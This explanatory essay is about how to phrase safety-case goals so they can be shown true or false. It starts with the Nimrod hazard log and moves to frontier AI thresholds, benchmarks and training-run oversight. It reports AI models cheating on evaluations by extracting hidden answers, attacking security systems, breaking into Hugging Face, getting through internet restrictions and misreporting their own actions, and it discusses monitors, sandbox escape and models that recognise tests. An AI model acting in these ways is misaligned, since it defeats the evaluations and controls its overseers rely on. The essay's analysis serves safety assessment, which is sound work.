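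Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary. When BAE Systems presented its part of the work as complete in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed it off without reading any of them. The team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not.

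This safety case already had a third entry, "Open", which meant roughly "undecided". But nothing prevented the people who prepared it from declaring the work finished while 40% of the hazards were still "Open". Changing H73 from "Open" to "Tolerable" without adequate evidence made the record worse, because an "Open" entry at least shows that the hazard still needs investigation.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated Tim Kelly's warning about the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". An author may support this goal by citing the hazard log, even though the record there is much less straightforward. A careful reader of the Nimrod log in 2004 could at best have called the goal undecided. It was in fact false, because nobody had adequately mitigated hazard H73.

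Some errors in the safety case were precise claims that people could have checked. *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK military manual on safety cases for aircraft, lists several. According to the safety case, the area where the fire broke out had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. The safety case also described the hot duct as in use only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight.

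The safety case also put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. By 2006, the operational fleet was having about one leak a fortnight. If the figure applied to a whole aircraft, this would imply 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night. If it applied to each coupling, the claim should have specified this. Based on service records, the manual calls the figure far too optimistic.

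Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that people would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. A new name might encourage the right attitude, but a rule that no one may sign off a case with unexplained open hazards would be easier to enforce.

### Goals over time

A satisfied goal can become false without anyone editing the safety case. Suppose the goal is "The model in the car finds a person in at least 180 of the 200 test images that show one". This is true of version 2, which finds 184. The developers then retrain the model and install version 4, which finds only 176. The goal is now false because "the model in the car" refers to version 4.

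If the author had written "Version 2 of the model", the goal would still be true, but it would no longer support a parent goal about the car, which now uses version 4. Naming the version doesn't prevent this problem, but it makes the problem much easier to find, because a program can compare the version in the goal with the version in the car.

Physical wear can also make a goal false. The Nimrod safety case described the hot ducts as insulated, but some of the insulation was in poor condition and parts of the ducts had none. For a car, the goal "The camera lens is clear" might be true at the factory and false after two winters of grit. Adding a date changes it to "The camera lens was clear on 1 March 2026", which remains true but gives weaker support for a claim about today as time passes.

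Engineers sometimes discover a defect that was there all along. If they find in May that the model has always made errors on a particular road sign, a goal that ruled out those errors was already false in January. They then need to reconsider decisions they have already made, as well as future ones.

*MASSC Issue 3* requires the person responsible for an aircraft's safety case to report on it before flying begins and every year after that. This review includes questions about whether current or planned use differs from the intended use, and whether the evidence still applies. The manual also recommends clearly defining the aircraft's operations and environments, so that it is easier to notice when a new operation falls outside the existing argument.

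Some changes are so routine that the goal should allow for them. The manual gives the example "All aircrew are qualified", which would be false whenever a trainee flew. The manual replaces this with the goal that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction by qualified instructors. This can remain true as trainees come and go, and it describes more accurately how the unit works.

Old hazard log entries are worth keeping because a team that later changes the system can see why earlier teams closed a hazard and check whether their reason still holds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* instructs teams to close and mark hazards that are no longer relevant, never to delete them, and to keep the log for the system's whole life.

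An annual report may suit an aircraft whose design changes slowly, but a manufacturer that installed a new model every month would spend most of the year relying on a report about models it had already replaced. People update a *dynamic* safety case throughout the system's life, using data from its operation. A satisfied goal could return to "undecided" automatically when the model version changes or when its evidence passes an expiry date. OntoGSN's search for solutions more than 180 days old is a simple check of this kind.

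Dong and colleagues propose continuously monitoring the main quantities in their reliability calculation. For the person detector, one such quantity is the share of people who are out at night. The detector finds 97% of people by day but only 76% at night, so its overall recall drops below 90% if this share rises above about 34%. A goal of "at least 90%" then becomes false even though the model has not changed.

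The manufacturer could watch for this by counting the people the car detects by day and by night, but the count would understate the share out at night because the car misses more people then. When 34% of the people on the road are out at night, they make up only about 29% of those the car detects, so an alarm set at 34% of detections would go off too late. The manufacturer would have to set it at 29% or lower, or estimate the share from a source that does not depend on the detector.

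## True-or-false goals for the most capable general-purpose models

The person detector has one task, and its developers can try to list the conditions it will operate in. Nobody can write such a list for the most capable general-purpose models, which researchers call *frontier models*. People use the same model to draft letters, repair software and look for security flaws, and the developer can't predict what else they will use it for. Yet a safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats this requirement when discussing frontier models.

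The goal "The model's accuracy over its operating domain is at least 0.93" has no definite meaning if the model has no operating domain. An author can avoid this problem by claiming that the model cannot do certain things in any setting.

### Inability arguments

In an *inability argument*, the author claims that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument for a widely available model. The sketch divides the top claim into capability "red lines", and the evidence should show that the model crosses none of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper includes a warning that a real case like it might be unsound.

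The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) set out a safety argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The template starts from *risk models*, which describe how an AI model could contribute to an attack. The developer derives *proxy tasks* from them to stand in for the real attacks, decides how to test the model on those tasks, and connects the results to the main claim. The table turns each step into a goal, with invented wording and numbers.

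| Step | Possible goal | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | "This list includes every way the model could seriously worsen cyberattacks" | Finding another way would show it false, but nothing could show it true |
| Proxy tasks | "Any model that could carry out a listed attack could complete at least one of these 40 tasks" | A counterexample would show it false, but support comes mainly from expert judgement |
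| Evaluation settings | "No user could get better results from the model on these tasks than the testers did" | A user who did better would show it false, but nothing could show it true |
| Results | "The model completed none of the 40 tasks in ten attempts at each" | Yes, from the test records |

All four goals are true or false, and together they establish that the model can't seriously worsen cyberattacks. Only the goal about results is decidable. The lack of an operating domain is still a problem, because the goal about users covers every prompt and tool that anyone might try.

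The person detector's manufacturer wants the model to pass, so difficult test images are the cautious choice. In an inability argument, the developer wants the model to fail. The cautious choice is then a task easier than a real attack, because a model that fails a harder task might still manage the attack.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi doubts that any testers can draw out every ability that internet users will after release, and concludes that thresholds must allow for this. Someone writing a safety argument could follow this advice by setting the test's limit well below the level of ability that would be dangerous.

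METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a conclusion of this general kind about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier models with respect to two dangers, automating AI research and copying itself beyond anyone's control. METR based this judgement partly on the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated this at 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

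### Three time horizons for one model

A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose a safety case contains the goal "GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon is below 40 hours". METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and whether the goal is true depends on which calculation is used.

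| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Verdict on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Narrowly supported |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Undecided |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published | Apparently false |

In the top row, the interval ends at the limit. If it leaves 2.5% on each side, as is usual, a one-sided 95% bound would be somewhat below 40 hours. In the middle row, the estimate is above the limit, but the interval runs from about a day and a half to more than five years of work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. An estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

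The goal is ambiguous because its author has not chosen a scoring rule. Adding "counting cheating attempts as failures" would remove the ambiguity, but this may be the wrong rule for an inability argument. A model that steals an answer might have been able to solve the task, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do. Stealing the answer may also take skills that matter for cyberattacks. A cautious author would require the goal to hold under all three rules, and on METR's figures it does not.

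METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led METR to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A safety case that uses this conclusion should cite METR's reasons and omit the time horizon, which would make the support look more exact than it was.

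### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A *harness* is the software that presents a task to a model, passes on the model's actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two of them. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

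| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The goal "GPT-6 Astra scores below 90% on ARC-AGI-3" is true at every effort level with the Standard harness and false at every level with the Provider Adapter. With a 50% threshold, the goal's author would have to specify the effort level as well as the harness, because the Standard scores fall on both sides of 50%.

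The percentage also needs a definition. It measures how efficiently the model plays compared with a human baseline, so 62.7% does not mean that the model solved 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

OpenAI published that estimate in July, before Astra's release, when it complained that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest records once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's products use both settings, so OpenAI's harness is closer to what customers get.

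ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, and publishes both sets of results with labels. Without the labels, people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score almost 13 times as high as Sol's, but the ratio is about eight when both models use the same harness.

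The Provider Adapter result is the relevant one for an inability argument, because users can have those features and the argument's author needs to know the most the model can do. A developer prefers the higher-scoring harness when advertising its model, but would prefer the lower-scoring one when arguing that the same model is too weak to be dangerous. Naming the harness in the goal prevents the developer from using one score for customers and the other for reviewers without anyone noticing.

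### A benchmark with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. A safety case that relied on the scores would need a conformance goal such as "For every problem, the hidden tests accept any correct solution to the problem as described".

OpenAI had good reason to believe this in 2024. It created the set by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with faults. But in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

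- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** demand details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for more than the description requests. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also cover two others.
- **Other faults (5.1%)** fit neither group.

The conformance goal was therefore false. At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for its model.

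Suppose a developer supports an inability argument with the goal "The model solves fewer than 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified". If the faults made all 82 affected problems impossible to solve, even a perfect programmer would score only 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The goal would be true of any model that solved the problems honestly, so it would provide no evidence of inability. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

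OpenAI also found that memorised answers could inflate scores. Every model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, presumably because they were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included knowledge of a later software release. Overestimating a model's capability is the cautious error in an inability argument, but faulty tests underestimate it. It is unclear how far the two errors cancel out, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

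OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its later audit found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. For the older benchmark, the goal "Three experts reviewed every problem" was decidable and true, but it only weakly supported the claim that the tests were right.

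### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Developers have published their own thresholds, which work much like the red lines in an inability argument. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as capability that could create unprecedented new ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development.

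These general descriptions are too vague to test, but the framework has more specific conditions for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of them:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

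"Astra is Critical" is therefore true if either condition holds. To show that it is false, OpenAI would have to rule out both, so a developer needs much more evidence to declare a model below the threshold than above it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. The goal "Astra is below Critical" was therefore undecided. Without waiting for an answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described Astra as a model that "may" meet the threshold.

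Acting on an undecided goal in this way is sensible if a mistake could be severe. The rule is roughly "Treat a model as Critical until there is good evidence that it isn't", which puts the burden of missing evidence on the developer. The opposite rule would have let OpenAI carry on as before until somebody proved that Astra was dangerous.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

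Someone could dispute this on the wording. OpenAI's two announcements don't specify how many is "many", and one browser and one operating system may not be enough. The September announcement also paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. For example, a person who chose the target and restarted the model twice would have intervened without guiding each step.

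The vagueness probably did little harm here, since OpenAI interpreted the wording cautiously. It would matter more if a company used the same wording to argue that a model was *not* Critical. For example, the company could argue that a model that had broken into three hardened systems was still below the threshold because three isn't "many".

Once Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI could no longer use an inability argument about cyberattacks, so the case for release depended on safeguards. OpenAI believes these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is no more definite than "sufficiently mitigated" in the factory press argument. In a test of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement is large, but OpenAI gave no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether 85% would have been enough.

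### Thresholds for faster AI research

A threshold can contain a number and still be hard to apply. Suppose a developer will tighten its safeguards when "AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of our research". The team used to produce 30 useful results a quarter and now produces 66, which is 2.2 times as many. But the team has also grown by 20%. If results rise in proportion to staff, it would now produce 36 a quarter without AI, and the increase that AI caused is

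66 / 36 ≈ 1.8.

The goal "AI has not doubled the pace of our research" is false on the simple count and true after the adjustment. Nobody can observe how fast the team would have worked without AI, so the developer has to decide beforehand how to estimate that pace. The developer also has to define a useful result and say how many quarters an increase must last to count as "sustained".

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses as its main example the first safety framework of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Kasirzadeh criticises the framework for not rigorously justifying its quantitative thresholds and for leaving its descriptions of safety levels open-ended. She also wants developers to be accountable for false negatives, in which they place a dangerous model at too low a level.

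### Who judges

AI developers mostly judge their own models, whereas an outside authority reviews the safety case for a driverless car. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Anthropic sends high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind's internal councils approve the response. Companies still did most testing internally in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

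METR, which is independent of OpenAI, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This makes the wording of a threshold matter more, because if the company that wrote "many" also decides what it means, outsiders can only check whether the company has been consistent.

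### Goals for a training run

After the Astra announcement, OpenAI turned to risks that arise while a model is still in training. In July 2026, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

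The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the recommendations. The recommendations are instructions, so an author has to rewrite them as true-or-false propositions before they can serve as goals. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Recommendation | Possible goal | What the author still has to justify |
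|---|---|---|
| Hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | "No automated grader in this run receives the model's reasoning" | Very little, since engineers can inspect the settings |
| Keep tamper-proof records | "The run saves every agent transcript to write-once storage" | Very little |
| Monitor with high recall | "The monitor detects at least 95% of 400 planted misaligned actions" | The 95%, and whether planted actions resemble real ones |
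| Attack the sandbox (the isolated test environment) to find gaps | "The model failed to escape in all of the last 299 attempts" | Whether the attempts cover the ways it might escape |
| Track whether the model recognises tests, and set blocking thresholds | "The model's reasoning mentions being tested in under 2% of tasks" | The 2%, and whether it can recognise a test without mentioning it |

The 299 attempts are the ones the security team thought of. If they were an independent random sample instead, they would support an escape rate below 1% per attempt with 95% confidence. Earlier that September, an OpenAI agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot.

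A true-or-false goal is easier to write for a training run than for a released model. The run has a fixed set of computers, a known set of tasks and an end date, which together are close to an operating domain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access. "The computers in this run have no live internet access" would be a good goal for engineers to test. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the models by staff and the public, where the tasks are open-ended.

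Goals about a model's motives are harder to support. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra difficult hacking tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If OpenAI's records are right, "Astra made no such attempt in these tests" is true. This does not establish "Astra stays within its authorised scope", because a model that recognised the test could produce the same result. In its report on Sol, METR took some comfort from seeing the model misbehave openly, and said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

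Such tests can still count against a model. OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding that it was less honest about its own actions and more likely to exceed what users authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed this decision and the training guidelines. He was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

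By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. Like "safe" in a top goal, "sufficient" is acceptable if the goals beneath it are definite enough to give it a meaning.

### Do published thresholds bind their authors?

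Supporters value thresholds because a company commits to them before it knows the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. An early forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, praised the idea of tying decisions to test results "in a prespecified way", though its author thought OpenAI's thresholds were too high. The law now adds some pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

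The Astra decisions are fairly good evidence for this view. OpenAI stated the same two conditions in August and September, and it delayed parts of a valuable product's development because of them. It might have delayed them without a written threshold, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders would then have had no standard to hold it to.

Critics can point out that OpenAI also controls the rules. AiNews quotes a clause in the 2025 framework under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, after checking carefully, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same update moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. In August 2026, with Astra close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI was looking to revise the framework again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.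 A framework from 2023 was bound to need changes, so none of this shows bad faith, but "Astra's successor is below Critical" could become true because OpenAI had edited a definition. Including the framework's version and date in the goal would make such a change visible, just as naming the model version does for a test result.

False precision is a risk even if nobody changes the rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They suggest basing the limits on *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, its perplexity is

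exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

and a lower value means better predictions. A goal such as "The model's perplexity is at least 8" looks as exact as a goal can be.

But perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign a passage the same overall probability, so that −Σ ln pᵢ is 260 for both. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 100, the perplexities are e² ≈ 7.4 and e^2.6 ≈ 13.5. The goal is then false for one model and true for the other, although they predict the passage equally well.

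OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and only the company whose model the goal concerns can determine whether the goal is true. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could use those techniques to make a model far more capable while its perplexity stayed at 8.
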